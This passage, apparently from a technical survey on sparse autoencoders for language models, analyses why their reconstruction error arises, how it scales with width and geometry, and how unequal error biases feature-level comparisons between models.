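| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1,540 | 33.0% | 4,700 | 4.2 million |

The total variance in Qwen is more than 30 times that in GPT-2 and nearly 100 times that in Pythia-1.4B. Almost all of this difference comes from massive activations, since the variance outside PC1 differs by less than a factor of three. Even that smaller difference is enough to reverse the ranking of GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B. GPT-2 has the larger squared error, although its SAEs leave out a smaller share of the content.

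Activation scale affects training as well as scoring. With an L1 or L0 penalty, the loss is squared error plus λ times the penalty, so the same λ encourages sparsity much less in a model with large activations. The Llama and Gemma suites were therefore trained on rescaled activations.

### What a fair comparison needs

To compare the reconstruction error of two models, a researcher has to hold several things fixed. Each of them can change the result by as much as the differences between families, or more:

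- The SAEs should sit at the same relative depth. In Pythia-1.4B, one recipe raised the loss by 0.44 nats more in the last layer than in the middle one.
- They should have the same L0 on the test text, not just the same target in training. In GPT-2, going from 32 to 128 active latents lowered content FVU from 18.3 to 11.3 percent.
- They should be equally wide relative to the model's dimension. In GPT-2, content FVU was 17.6 percent with two latents per dimension and 13.1 percent with eight.
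- The test passages should be the same, with the same length and the same special tokens left out, and the training text should be equally close to them.
- The activations should have the same normalisation and the score the same denominator, with PC1 reported separately.

Researchers can safely ignore numerical precision. Lieberum and colleagues found a negligible difference between running the model and SAE in 32-bit and in 16-bit arithmetic.

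The comparisons discussed here meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| Comparison | Depth | L0 | Width ÷ dimension | Tokens | Normalisation and denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own scores | all layers | varies | varies | different texts | different |
| Delisle and Tan, released suites | early to late | 20 to 127 | 5 to 171 | same text, exclusions vary | same, except for GPT-2 |
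| Bangachev and colleagues | middle | same | 5 to 14 | same captions, averaged over tokens | same, formula unclear |
| Delisle and Tan, shared recipe | middle | same | 4 | same text | same |

Only the last comparison meets all of them, and even there it is debatable whether using the same L0 is fair. Sixty-four active latents are 8 percent of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 but less than 2 percent of the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B. If larger models represent more features at once, a fixed L0 favours small models, which may be one reason that content FVU rises from 11 percent in the smallest Pythia model to 28 percent in the largest. Scaling L0 with the number of dimensions would remove that advantage, but people would then have to read more latents per token in large models. The fairer choice depends on whether the aim is to measure how well a short description can do or how compressible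 the activations are.

The shared recipe is also small in scale, and none of these comparisons uses the same recipe for Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT models at the scale of the released suites.

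## Why error remains in large dictionaries

Wider SAEs have lower reconstruction error, but even those with millions of latents fail to reconstruct a substantial part of the activation. The dictionary may still be too small, or training may have made poor use of it. The activation may also contain something that no short sum of fixed directions can express. In each case, a different change to the SAE or its training should lower the error, so researchers can test these explanations separately.

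### Width, sparsity and the floor

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the network, and fitted a formula to their normalised errors. For an SAE with M latents, k of them active, the formula is

error = exp(α + β₁ ln k + β₂ ln M + γ ln k · ln M) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

with α = −0.50, β₁ = 0.26, β₂ = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. Only the first term contains M. The second is a floor that extra width cannot lower.

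At k = 32, ln k is 3.47 and the formula reduces to

error = 1.49 × M^(−0.163) + 0.20

With 131,072 latents, the error is 0.22 + 0.20 = 0.42. With 16.8 million latents, it is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. Making the SAE 128 times as wide removes just over half of the first term, and the floor of 0.20 makes up two thirds of the remaining error. Halving the first term again would take about 70 times as many latents, or 1.2 billion.

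The same calculation for other values of k gives:

| Active latents (k) | Width exponent | Error at 131,072 latents | Error at 16.8 million | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Increasing the number of active latents (k) lowers the error floor a little and makes widening the SAE more effective. At 131,072 latents, going from 32 to 128 active latents lowers the error as much as making the SAE about 19 times as wide, but people then have four times as many active latents to read. The formula applies only while k is far below the number of dimensions.

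Nobody has observed the floor directly. It is a constant that improved the fit, and at k = 32 the error given by the formula for a 16.8-million-latent SAE is still well above it. Gao and colleagues did not initially expect a floor, and they suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, in the extreme case pure noise. Zaher and colleagues describe a supporting experiment in which OpenAI's researchers trained SAEs on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise. The width exponent was 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 small activations. Making an SAE 128 times as wide reduces its error by 18 percent at an exponent of 0.04 and by 72 percent at 0.26. An activation that is part structure and part noise would therefore produce an error curve that falls quickly and then looks flat, even if it never stops falling.

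The activations of larger language models are harder to reconstruct. Within the GPT-4 family, with k fixed at 32, Gao and colleagues needed more latents to reach the same error in larger models, and adding latents reduced the error more slowly. This may be because larger models represent more features, so a dictionary of a given size covers a smaller share of them, and 32 latents cover a smaller share of those present on any one token. The scaling curves are consistent with this explanation, but also with larger models having more content that is not sparse.

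### Latents that training leaves unused

An SAE can have fewer usable latents than its nominal width suggests, because some latents go dead, meaning they stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of latents were dead when they took no countermeasures, and they mention an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. They reduced the dead share to 7 percent in their own largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

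Wide SAEs also need more training data. For SAEs trained on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed before the error stopped falling grew roughly as M^0.65, where M is the number of latents, so an SAE 128 times as wide needs about 23 times as many tokens. Zaher and colleagues applied this rule to *Gemma Scope*. If 4 billion tokens are enough for the SAEs with 16,000 latents, those with a million need about 60 billion, but they were trained on 16 billion. Some of the error in the widest released SAEs may therefore come from stopping training too early. Training them until the error levels off and counting the live latents would test this.

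### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the error vector e itself. If e consists largely of features that have no latent yet, a simple linear map should be able to predict much of it from the activation x. Suppose a token's activation has a component a in the direction for French text, at right angles to everything else. The error in that direction depends on what the SAE does with it:

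| SAE | Error at a = 0.5 | Error at a = 1.5 | Error at a = 2 | Linear in a? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No latent for French | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | yes |
| Latent 10 percent too weak | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.2 | yes |
| Latent with a threshold of 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | no |

A linear map can exactly predict the error left by a missing latent, but not the error left by a latent that switches on too late.

Engels and colleagues tested this on 329 SAEs from *Gemma Scope* and *Llama Scope*. They used about 247,000 activations from the Pile, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each passage because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. They fitted each regression on 150,000 activations and scored it on the rest. The analysis had three steps:

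1. They predicted the squared length of e from x. The regression explained between 70 and 95 percent of the variance, depending on the SAE.
2. They predicted the whole vector e with a matrix B, so that Bx is the best linear guess at e. This explained between 15 and 72 percent.
3. They split the error into a linear part, Bx, and a nonlinear part, e − Bx, and measured the variance of x that x̂ and Bx together fail to explain. They call this the nonlinear FVU.

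"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" reports that a linear map from the SAE's input activation can predict about half of the error vector and over 90 percent of its norm. If an SAE has an FVU of 0.30 and half of its error is linearly predictable, its nonlinear FVU would be about 0.15.

In most layers, x predicted the length of the error much better than the identity of the token, the length of x, the number of active latents or the model's loss did, so none of these simpler quantities explains why the length is so predictable. Shrinkage is also linear, but it explains only a little of how well Bx predicts the error vector. *Gemma Scope* reconstructions are about 10 percent shorter than the activations. If B merely corrected this, Bx would point the same way as x, but the cosine between them was only about 0.5.

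In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the linear part of the error shrinks as SAEs get wider at a fixed L0, while the nonlinear FVU stays roughly constant. The same holds for individual tokens. In the earlier and later layers that Engels and colleagues checked, the nonlinear part fell somewhat with width, although few SAEs are available there. It also falls when more latents are active. Large SAEs tend to reconstruct the same tokens poorly as small ones do, so researchers can predict where a larger SAE will fail before training it.

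### What the nonlinear part might be

Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense remainder, and that the SAE learns only the most common features and makes mistakes in using them. The error would then consist of the features the SAE did not learn, the dense remainder, and the SAE's mistakes. They expect the linear part of the error to contain mostly the unlearned features and the dense remainder, and the nonlinear part mostly the mistakes.

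A test of whether the regression can separate dense content from mistakes introduced by the SAE used artificial activations, made by adding known amounts of noise to the SAE's own reconstructions. Noise added to the input, which imitates dense content, correlated 0.98 with the estimate of dense content and 0.14 with the estimate of introduced mistakes. Noise added to the output, which imitates introduced mistakes, correlated 0.10 with the estimate of dense content and 0.90 with the estimate of introduced mistakes. But the method did not work as expected on sums of random vectors, even without noise. Its success therefore depends on details of how features are arranged, and Shi and colleagues describe the sparse-plus-dense model as a proposed explanation rather than an identified decomposition.

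Superposition prevents a linear map from separating features perfectly, so some of each missing feature ends up in the nonlinear part of the error. The size of that part is therefore an upper limit on the mistakes the SAE introduces.

Engels and colleagues compared the linear and nonlinear parts of the error in an SAE with 16,000 latents in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the two parts are about equal in size. They trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the linear part left 54 percent of the variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear part left 59 percent. Automated explanations of the latents were also about 5 percentage points more accurate for the linear part. Both results fit the idea that the nonlinear part has fewer features left to learn, but the gaps are small. They would probably be larger if one part were made of features and the other of something else entirely.

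Leaving out the nonlinear part of the error also raises the language model's loss. When Engels and colleagues added the linear and nonlinear parts back to the reconstruction separately during splicing, each reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more benefit from the linear part. So the error that persists in wide SAEs contains information the model uses.

They also tried two ways to reduce the nonlinear error. The first replaced the SAE's encoder, which chooses latents in a single step, with a slower search that might choose better ones from the same dictionary. They froze the decoder and used gradient pursuit, an algorithm that adds latents one at a time and readjusts their strengths, with the same number of active latents as before. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5 percent, but the nonlinear FVU hardly changed. If the nonlinear error came from the encoder's mistakes,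 a better choice of latents should have corrected many of them. The error more likely comes from the dictionary, or from the assumption that a sum of a few latents is enough to reconstruct the activation.

Latents from earlier in the model helped more in predicting the nonlinear part of the error. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error in layer 20 from SAE reconstructions of the previous layer's residual stream and of nearby attention and MLP outputs. Each of these explained 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10 percent of the total error. The SAE's own output x̂ explained 50 percent of the nonlinear error, but this figure is partly circular because the nonlinear error, x − x̂ − Bx, includes x̂ by definition.

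### Curved sets of activations

Some concepts have a continuous range of values, and the corresponding activations lie along a curve or surface, which mathematicians call a manifold. An SAE can cover a curve with many latents, each responsible for a short stretch. Suppose activations lie on a circle, and the SAE has N evenly spaced directions and one active latent. The worst case is an activation halfway between two directions, at an angle of 180°/N from each. The share of its squared length that the SAE misses is sin²(180°/N):

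| Latents on the circle | Largest error |
|---|---|
| 8 | 14.6% |
| 16 | 3.8% |
| 64 | 0.24% |

The error on the circle keeps falling as the number of latents N grows, so it has no floor. But a single concept then needs many latents, and the number rises steeply with the manifold's dimension. Halving the spacing between latents takes twice as many on a curve, four times as many on a surface, and about a million times as many in 20 dimensions. No SAE can grow that much, so the error on a high-dimensional manifold can appear to have a floor even when it doesn't.

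An SAE can also reconstruct a manifold with low error without describing it well. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) identifies many curved structures in a language model that affect its behaviour, and shows that an SAE can tile them with latents for particular values while staying sparse and reconstructing accurately. In practice, the tiling is often fragmented into separate local detectors, and comparing the latents' directions does not always show that they belong together. Someone reading the dictionary would then see many narrow concepts where the model has one continuous quantity.

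### How scaling changes from layer to layer

The GPT-4 formula describes one layer. Zaher and colleagues fitted scaling curves at all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using the 844 *Gemma Scope* SAEs. Error rises through the early layers, peaks around the middle, dips, and rises sharply at the end. Changing the sparsity raises or lowers the whole profile without changing its shape, and the profile was nearly the same on two collections of text.

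The benefit of extra width also varies by layer. At 50 active latents, the width exponent is high in the first layers, lowest in the middle, and peaks again about five sixths of the way through the network, the relative depth at which OpenAI trained its GPT-4 SAEs. If GPT-4 resembles Gemma in this respect, the published formula describes a layer where width helps more than it would in the middle. Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear error in the middle of the network did not fall with width.

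To explain these differences, Zaher and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension and curvature of the activations at each layer. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which activations vary locally. To measure curvature, they found the main directions of variation around an activation and checked how much more variance fell outside those directions among its 200 nearest neighbours than among its 30 nearest. On a flat surface, the increase is small.

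Curvature alone explained 98 percent of the variation in the width exponent between layers in the 2B model and 93 percent in the 9B model. Layers with more curvature gained less from extra width. Curvature changes smoothly with depth, so it might predict the exponent only because it tracks a layer's position. To test this, Zaher and colleagues held out blocks of neighbouring layers, along with the layer on each side, and predicted their exponents from the remaining layers. Dimension and curvature together explained 83 percent of the variation in the 2B model and 96 percent in the 9B model. The best formula based only on depth did worse than guessing the average in the 2B model and explained 18 percent in the 9B model.

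This is good evidence that geometry carries information about particular layers, although another test was inconclusive. On held-out layers, geometry did not predict the variation that depth left unexplained, nor did depth predict what geometry left unexplained. Data from the two Gemma models are not enough to fully separate geometry from depth.

### Separating dimension from curvature

Dimension and curvature also rise and fall together in Gemma, so Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial manifolds in which they could set the two independently. Each manifold started as a flat space of 4 to 16 dimensions inside a 128-dimensional space, and they bent all but 13 of them by a chosen amount. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on each manifold, at five widths from 256 to 4,096, using the same stopping rule for all of them.

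They analysed the 113 curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions. With fewer dimensions, 32 latents are enough to cover both a flat patch of the manifold and the directions in which it bends. (A d-dimensional manifold needs up to d + d(d + 1)/2 directions for this, which is 27 for d = 6 and 35 for d = 7.) The numbers are the share of variation that each property explained on its own:

| Property | Rate of improvement with width | Error at the largest width |
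|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 82% | 23% |
| Curvature | 9% | 51% |

The SAEs reconstructed the flat manifolds almost perfectly, with errors below 0.002 percent. Dimension mainly determines how quickly the error falls as the dictionary grows, and curvature mainly determines how much is left at the largest width. In Gemma, though, curvature was the best predictor of the rate, probably because a floor on the error makes the curve look shallower. In the GPT-4 formula, for example, the part of the error that shrinks has an exponent of 0.16, but a simple power law drawn through the total errors of 0.42 and 0.30 has an exponent of only 0.07.

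### Six fitted floors

Most Gemma layers have SAEs of only two widths, too few to estimate an error floor. Zaher and colleagues could fit one at six layers, three in each model, which had SAEs of three to seven widths. In both models, the layers with higher dimension and curvature had higher floors. At the three layers in the 2B model, the error above the floor shrank with width at an almost constant exponent, between 0.38 and 0.40. When they fitted the error without a floor, the exponent fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose, so nearly all of this apparent slowdown in error reduction came from the floor.

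The agreement in order is encouraging, but the three layers in one model would match a predicted order by chance one time in six, and those in both models would match one time in 36. The six points also can't separate the effect of dimension from that of curvature, because both rank the layers in the same order. They don't establish that the floors are permanent either, because each floor is extrapolated beyond the widest SAE, and the widest SAEs were the least adequately trained. Stopping their training early raises their error and flattens the end of the curve, as a real floor would.

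Researchers also disagree on theoretical grounds about whether curvature can cause a permanent error floor. Shi and colleagues conclude that curvature alone does not establish a nonzero floor. The circle example supports this, since an infinitely wide SAE can place a latent at every point. Zaher and colleagues argue that a floor remains even with infinitely many latents, because a short sum of directions spans a flat space and a curved manifold must depart from it. Their more cautious conclusion is better supported, that extra width reduces the error from curvature only slowly at the sizes people can train.

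### Text the SAE has not learned

An SAE learns latents for whatever is common in its training text. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models on medical questions and answers alone, and compared them with general-purpose *Gemma Scope* SAEs of the same width. The medical SAEs consistently explained about 15 to 20 percent more variance and recovered more of the model's loss, although they trained on only 49 million tokens. A linear map could predict less of their remaining error, as one would expect if the general-purpose SAEs had been missing medical features.

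About 94 percent of the medical examples came from a single collection of multiple-choice exam questions, so some of the gain may come from learning the format. But the latents do include medical concepts such as infectious mononucleosis and damage to hair cells in the ear. Many of the *Gemma Scope* latents active on the same texts represent common words like "often" and "used".

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, tested for missing features more directly. They left a general SAE unchanged and trained a second, small SAE to predict its error on one kind of text. The second SAE reads x, outputs an estimate of e, and has 1,024 latents with about five active per token. Adding its output to x̂ gives the new reconstruction. They did this for an SAE of their own on Qwen-2.5-7B and for one from *Llama Scope*. The losses are those of the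 language model with the reconstruction spliced in:

| Text | Model | Unexplained variance | After adding the second SAE | Loss | After adding the second SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Qwen | 42.9% | 28.4% | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Chemistry | Llama | 44.9% | 29.8% | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Russian | Qwen | 54.5% | 27.5% | 4.72 | 2.06 |
| Russian | Llama | 34.3% | 28.7% | 2.54 | 2.41 |
| UN debates | Qwen | 30.7% | 22.6% | 2.46 | 2.28 |
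| UN debates | Llama | 33.2% | 24.4% | 2.35 | 2.24 |

In Qwen, about a thousand extra latents halved the error on Russian text. Allowing five more active latents could hardly have done this by itself, so the general SAE must have lacked directions needed to reconstruct Russian text. Missing directions may also contribute to the high delta loss of *Gemma Scope* SAEs on multilingual parliamentary proceedings.

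On general text, the Qwen SAE left 28.1 percent of the variance unexplained. The second SAE reduced the unexplained variance on chemistry and Russian text only to about the same level. It removed the extra error from unfamiliar text but not the error present on all text.

Retraining the whole SAE on the UN debates lowered the error on them further, to 15 percent, but raised it on general text from 28 to 49 percent. When the number of latents is fixed, improving the reconstruction of one kind of text can worsen it for another. The second SAE avoided this, changing the error on general text by less than half a percentage point in Qwen.

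### Error as a sign of unfamiliar input

If unfamiliar text raises the error, a high error could indicate that an input is out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, tested this with a small GPT-2 model trained only on clean children's stories. They trained SAEs on the same stories and then introduced typos. With a typo in every word, the number of distinct latents active in a story rose by nearly 30 percent.

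They combine this effect with reconstruction error in an "energy score":

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ ln((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here s is the median error on the training data, zᵢ is the strength of latent i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples that activate it. A latent active on 1 percent of examples adds 4.6 times its strength, while one active on half of them adds nothing. With typos in half the words, the mean score rose from 527.9 to 568.7.

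The score seems to depend much more on rare latents than on error. If s is on the same scale as the error it divides, the first term is about 1 for a typical training token, far less than 528. The experiment therefore shows that typos activate unusual latents, but it provides little evidence about how well reconstruction error would work alone. The relative size of the two terms would be different for a TopK SAE, which cannot activate more latents for a strange input.

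The SAE and the language model had also been trained on the same stories, so whatever was new to one was new to the other, which is not generally the case. Qwen's general SAE left out more than half of the variance on Russian text, and splicing it in more than doubled the loss compared with the improved reconstruction, so the original activations contained a great deal of information about Russian that the SAE did not capture. A high error shows that an input is unfamiliar to the SAE, but not necessarily to the language model.

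### What a gap between two model families could indicate

Dead latents, short training, shrinkage and kinds of text missing from the training data are faults of the SAE, because retraining it can reduce the error they cause without changing the language model. The number of features active at once, the dimension and curvature of the activations, and any dense content may be properties of the language model. Even these cause error only because an SAE has to represent each activation as a sum of a few fixed directions. Another kind of decomposition might represent the same activations easily.

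When SAEs for two families have different errors, each possible reason suggests its own test:

| Possible reason | Test | Expected result if it is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Different training text | Train a small second SAE on each error, using the same text | The gap closes on that text |
| Dead latents or short training | Train both until the error levels off, and compare live latents | The gap closes |
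| Poor choice of latents | Run gradient pursuit with both dictionaries | The gap narrows |
| More features in one model | Increase width and the number of active latents | The gap narrows |
| Higher dimension or curvature | Measure both at the layers compared | The model with higher values gains less from width |
| More dense content | Fit floors using several widths | The gap remains at every width |

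A gap in reconstruction error between two models can come mostly from their dictionaries, as it did for Qwen and Llama on Russian text. General SAEs left 54.5 percent of the variance unexplained for Qwen and 34.3 percent for Llama. After each SAE gained 1,024 latents for Russian, Qwen had slightly less error than Llama. Koriagin and colleagues had trained the Qwen SAE on English educational web pages, while the Llama SAE came from another group and had different training text.

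Two SAEs trained with the same recipe on the same text could differ in reconstruction error because one model's activations are more curved at the layer the SAE reconstructs. Zaher and colleagues measured activation geometry only in Gemma 2, and it is unknown how much the geometry differs in the middle layers of Llama, Qwen and GPT models.

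## How missing variance biases a measurement made on features

When the SAEs for two models leave out different amounts of variance, a comparison of their latents can show a difference that does not exist between the models. The formulas below derive the size and direction of this bias from the identity x = x̂ + e and textbook statistics. They are not published results about SAEs, and their numbers are illustrative unless a source is named.

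### What a projection on x̂ leaves out

Let w be a concept's direction in activation space, with length one. A researcher can get w from a trained probe, from the average difference between texts with and without the concept, or from a latent's column in the decoder. The projection w·x measures how strongly the activation represents the concept, and it splits exactly:

w·x = w·x̂ + w·e

Averages split in the same way. Let δ be the average projection on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Measuring on x̂ gives rδ, where r is the fraction of this difference that the reconstruction retains. Usually r is below 1, but it can exceed 1 if the SAE amplifies the concept.

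For two models, A and B, the measured gap is

r_A δ_A − r_B δ_B = r̄ (δ_A − δ_B) + δ̄ (r_A − r_B)

where r̄ and δ̄ are the averages over the two models. The first term is the true gap, usually shrunk somewhat. The second term comes from the SAEs. It is present whenever they retain different shares, even if the true gap is zero, and it grows with the strength of the concept, so a strongly represented concept is not a safer one to compare.

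The variances of the reconstruction x̂ and the error e usually don't sum to the variance of x, because x̂ and e are usually correlated. If the projection of x̂ onto w is always exactly 60 percent of the correct value, the error has the other 40 percent, and the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) along w is 0.4², or 16 percent. An SAE can therefore explain 84 percent of the variance in a direction while its reconstruction understates the concept's strength by 40 percent.

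### Why a low FVU is no guarantee

Let V be the total variance of the activations and s the share of it along w. The FVU in that one direction is

FVU_w = E(w·e)² / (sV)

The projection of e on w cannot be longer than e itself, so E(w·e)² is at most E‖e‖², which equals FVU × V. This gives

FVU_w ≤ FVU / s

With an FVU of 20 percent and a concept that carries 0.2 percent of the total variance, the limit is 100. The error's variance is 100 times the concept's, so the error could contain the whole concept. An SAE would need an FVU of 0.02 percent or less to guarantee that it loses no more than a tenth of this concept's variance. The lowest content FVU among the released SAEs compared earlier was about 15 percent.

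The total error can be large enough to include all of a concept's variance even when little of that variance is lost. If the same error were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, each direction would get about 0.005 percent of the total variance, and the concept would lose only 2.4 percent of its own. The loss depends on how concentrated the error is, and a missing latent concentrates it along the direction that the latent would have covered.

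Explained variance can be badly misleading, as an experiment with known features shows. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 features active at a time. They trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, then looked for the latent closest to each true feature.

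When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. (A Matryoshka SAE also has to reconstruct activations from smaller parts of its dictionary.) For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Plain TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features.

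In a second version, the rarest features appeared in about 3 in a million samples and the most common in about 6 in 100. All four SAEs now explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

This is less surprising given how little rare features add to the variance. Here, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of the variance and the rarest 1,600 features account for about 0.7 percent, so missing all 1,600 would raise an SAE's FVU by less than one percentage point.

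These recovery rates should not be applied to language models. With 20 random directions active in only 100 dimensions, interference is severe. When one reads off a feature of strength 1, the other 19 typically add or subtract 0.44. A residual stream has thousands of dimensions, and its features are probably not arranged at random. But the experiment does show that an SAE can reconstruct well without finding the right features.

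Korznikov and colleagues got a related result on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, where they kept parts of the SAE at or near their random starting values. These restricted SAEs had an explained variance of 0.79, compared with 0.85 for fully trained ones. In the most successful variant, each decoder direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. The decoder can still learn a good deal within that limit, so the resulting dictionary is not random.

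For the same reason, *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of tests on synthetic data, scores explained variance separately from feature recovery. One recovery score pairs latents with true features one to one and measures how well their directions agree. Another, uniqueness, falls when several latents track the same feature.

### Random error and SAE error

Classical statistics has a well-known account of measurement error, and it is tempting to apply it here. Let c be a concept's true strength in a text, and let an outcome y, such as the probability that the model refuses a request, rise by β for each unit of c. The researcher observes only m = c + u, where u is random, averages zero and has nothing to do with c or y. Regressing y on m then gives an estimated slope of

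β × Var(c) / (Var(c) + Var(u))

With Var(c) = 4 and Var(u) = 1, the estimate is 80 percent of the true slope. Statisticians call this attenuation. It is fairly benign because it weakens a relationship but never reverses it. Anyone who knows the size of the error can also correct for it. Average strengths stay correct because the error averages to zero.

SAE error does not behave like this, because it depends on the input, as Engels and colleagues showed by predicting much of it from x. A more realistic model is m = rc + u, in which the SAE retains a share r of the concept and adds some noise. The estimated slope becomes

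β × r Var(c) / (r² Var(c) + Var(u))

Keeping Var(c) at 4 gives:

| Share retained (r) | Var(u) | Estimated slope ÷ true slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.67 |

In the last row, the concept looks weaker than it is, but its effect on the outcome looks stronger than it is, because the same change in y corresponds to a smaller change in m. In the third row, the two biases nearly cancel, so the estimate is almost right by coincidence.

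The retained share can also vary from text to text. Suppose an SAE retains 90 percent of a concept in ordinary prose and 60 percent in unusual prose. A concept that is equally strong in both will then seem weaker in unusual prose, and collecting more texts will only make the researcher more confident in the wrong answer.

### Missing latents, thresholds and shares

A missing latent can bias the results for latents that the SAE reconstructs perfectly. Imagine a researcher who wants to know which features make a chatbot refuse. A medical topic lowers the probability of refusal by 10 percentage points, while a request for a dangerous dose raises it by 50. Such requests are 30 percentage points more common among medical questions than among others. The SAE has a latent for medical topics but none for dangerous doses, so the regression can use only the first. The estimated effect of a medical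 topic is

−10 + 0.3 × 50 = +5 points

This is omitted-variable bias. The medical latent is active on exactly the right texts, but the estimate has the wrong sign, which attenuation alone could not have caused.

Counting the texts on which a latent is active can also mislead, because a latent with a threshold is inactive when the concept is present but weak. Suppose two models represent a concept in every text of a collection, and its strength follows the same normal distribution in both, with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.4. If the latent's threshold is 0.8 in the first model's SAE and 1.2 in the second's, the latent is active on 69 percent of the texts in the first model and 31 percent in the second. A report that the concept is "more than twice as frequent" in the first model would be wrong, because the difference comes entirely from the thresholds.

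A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k strongest latents on each token instead of applying a fixed threshold, so it can drop a latent when many others are stronger. The same concept at the same strength may therefore seem rarer in dense technical prose than in simple sentences.

Shares add another complication, because their denominator includes only what the SAE has learned. Suppose that political content makes up 10 of 100 units of feature activity in a model, and that an SAE reconstructs those 10 units perfectly but misses 40 units of other content. Politics now accounts for 10 of 60 units, or 16.7 percent instead of 10. In general,

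measured share = true share × (share of this concept retained ÷ average share retained)

where the average is weighted by activity. A measured share is correct only if the SAE retains the concept exactly as well as it retains everything else on average. Improving the latents for unrelated topics would change the result for politics.

### Two models, then two languages

Consider two models that represent a concept equally strongly. On texts about it, w·x averages 1.0 in both, and on other texts it averages zero. (Each model has its own w, and the researcher has put the projections in comparable units.) Model A's SAE retains 90 percent of the projection and model B's retains 60 percent:

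| Measured on | Model A | Model B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| x̂ | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| e | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

The gap of 0.3 measured on x̂ comes entirely from the SAEs, and an opposite gap in e cancels it. Unequal retention can also hide a real difference. If model B represented the concept 1.5 times as strongly as model A, the measurement on x̂ would be 0.9 for both.

Counting the texts whose strength is above a threshold, instead of comparing the strengths themselves, makes the false gap much larger. Suppose the true strength has a standard deviation of 0.2 in both models, and the researcher counts a text when its measured strength is above 0.75. Measured on x, 89 percent of the texts are counted in both models. Measured on x̂, 80 percent are counted in model A and 11 percent in model B.

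The problem would barely affect overall FVU. If the concept carries 0.2 percent of the variance, losing 40 percent of its projection adds 0.4² × 0.2, or 0.032 percentage points, to model B's FVU. Losing 10 percent adds 0.002 points to model A's. The two SAEs could produce this comparison even if their FVUs were the same to the nearest tenth of a percentage point.

The same bias can occur within one model. Suppose a model represents "the customer wants a refund" along the same direction, at strength 1.0, in English and in Russian. A single SAE, trained mostly on English, retains 90 percent of the projection in English and 60 percent in Russian. Measured on x̂, the representation appears weaker in Russian by the same 0.3.

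Within one model, w and the units are the same for both languages, so the researcher can compare w·x directly. But there is only one SAE, so the researcher cannot choose a better-matched pair. To test whether the SAE contributes to the gap, the researcher can add to x̂ the output of a second SAE trained on the Russian error, like the one Koriagin and colleagues used. If the gap shrinks, at least part of the original gap came from the first SAE.

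### How recent comparisons dealt with unequal error

The most careful treatment is in Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version using crosscoders, which give each latent one strength per token but a separate direction for each model. Earlier research had treated a latent as new in the chat model if its direction in the base model had a length of about zero. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this can go wrong when the crosscoder has an L1 penalty:

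- The base model may represent the concept more weakly, and the penalty then shrinks the latent's base direction to zero. The concept is still in the base activation, but it ends up in the reconstruction error. They call this complete shrinkage.
- Other latents may reconstruct the concept in the base model, so that it is in x̂ under a different name. They call this latent decoupling.

To detect both, they ask how well the supposedly new latent explains the base model's activations. If f is the latent's strength on a token, d its direction in the chat model and x the base activation, the best-fitting multiple of the latent is

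β = Σ f (d·x) / (‖d‖² Σ f²)

with the sums over tokens. This formula is linear in x, so the β for the activation is the β for x̂ plus the β for e. It is the identity w·x = w·x̂ + w·e again, with each token weighted by the latent's strength. A β on the base model's error indicates shrinkage, and one on its reconstruction indicates decoupling. Minder and colleagues divide each by the corresponding value for the chat model, and accept a latent as chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

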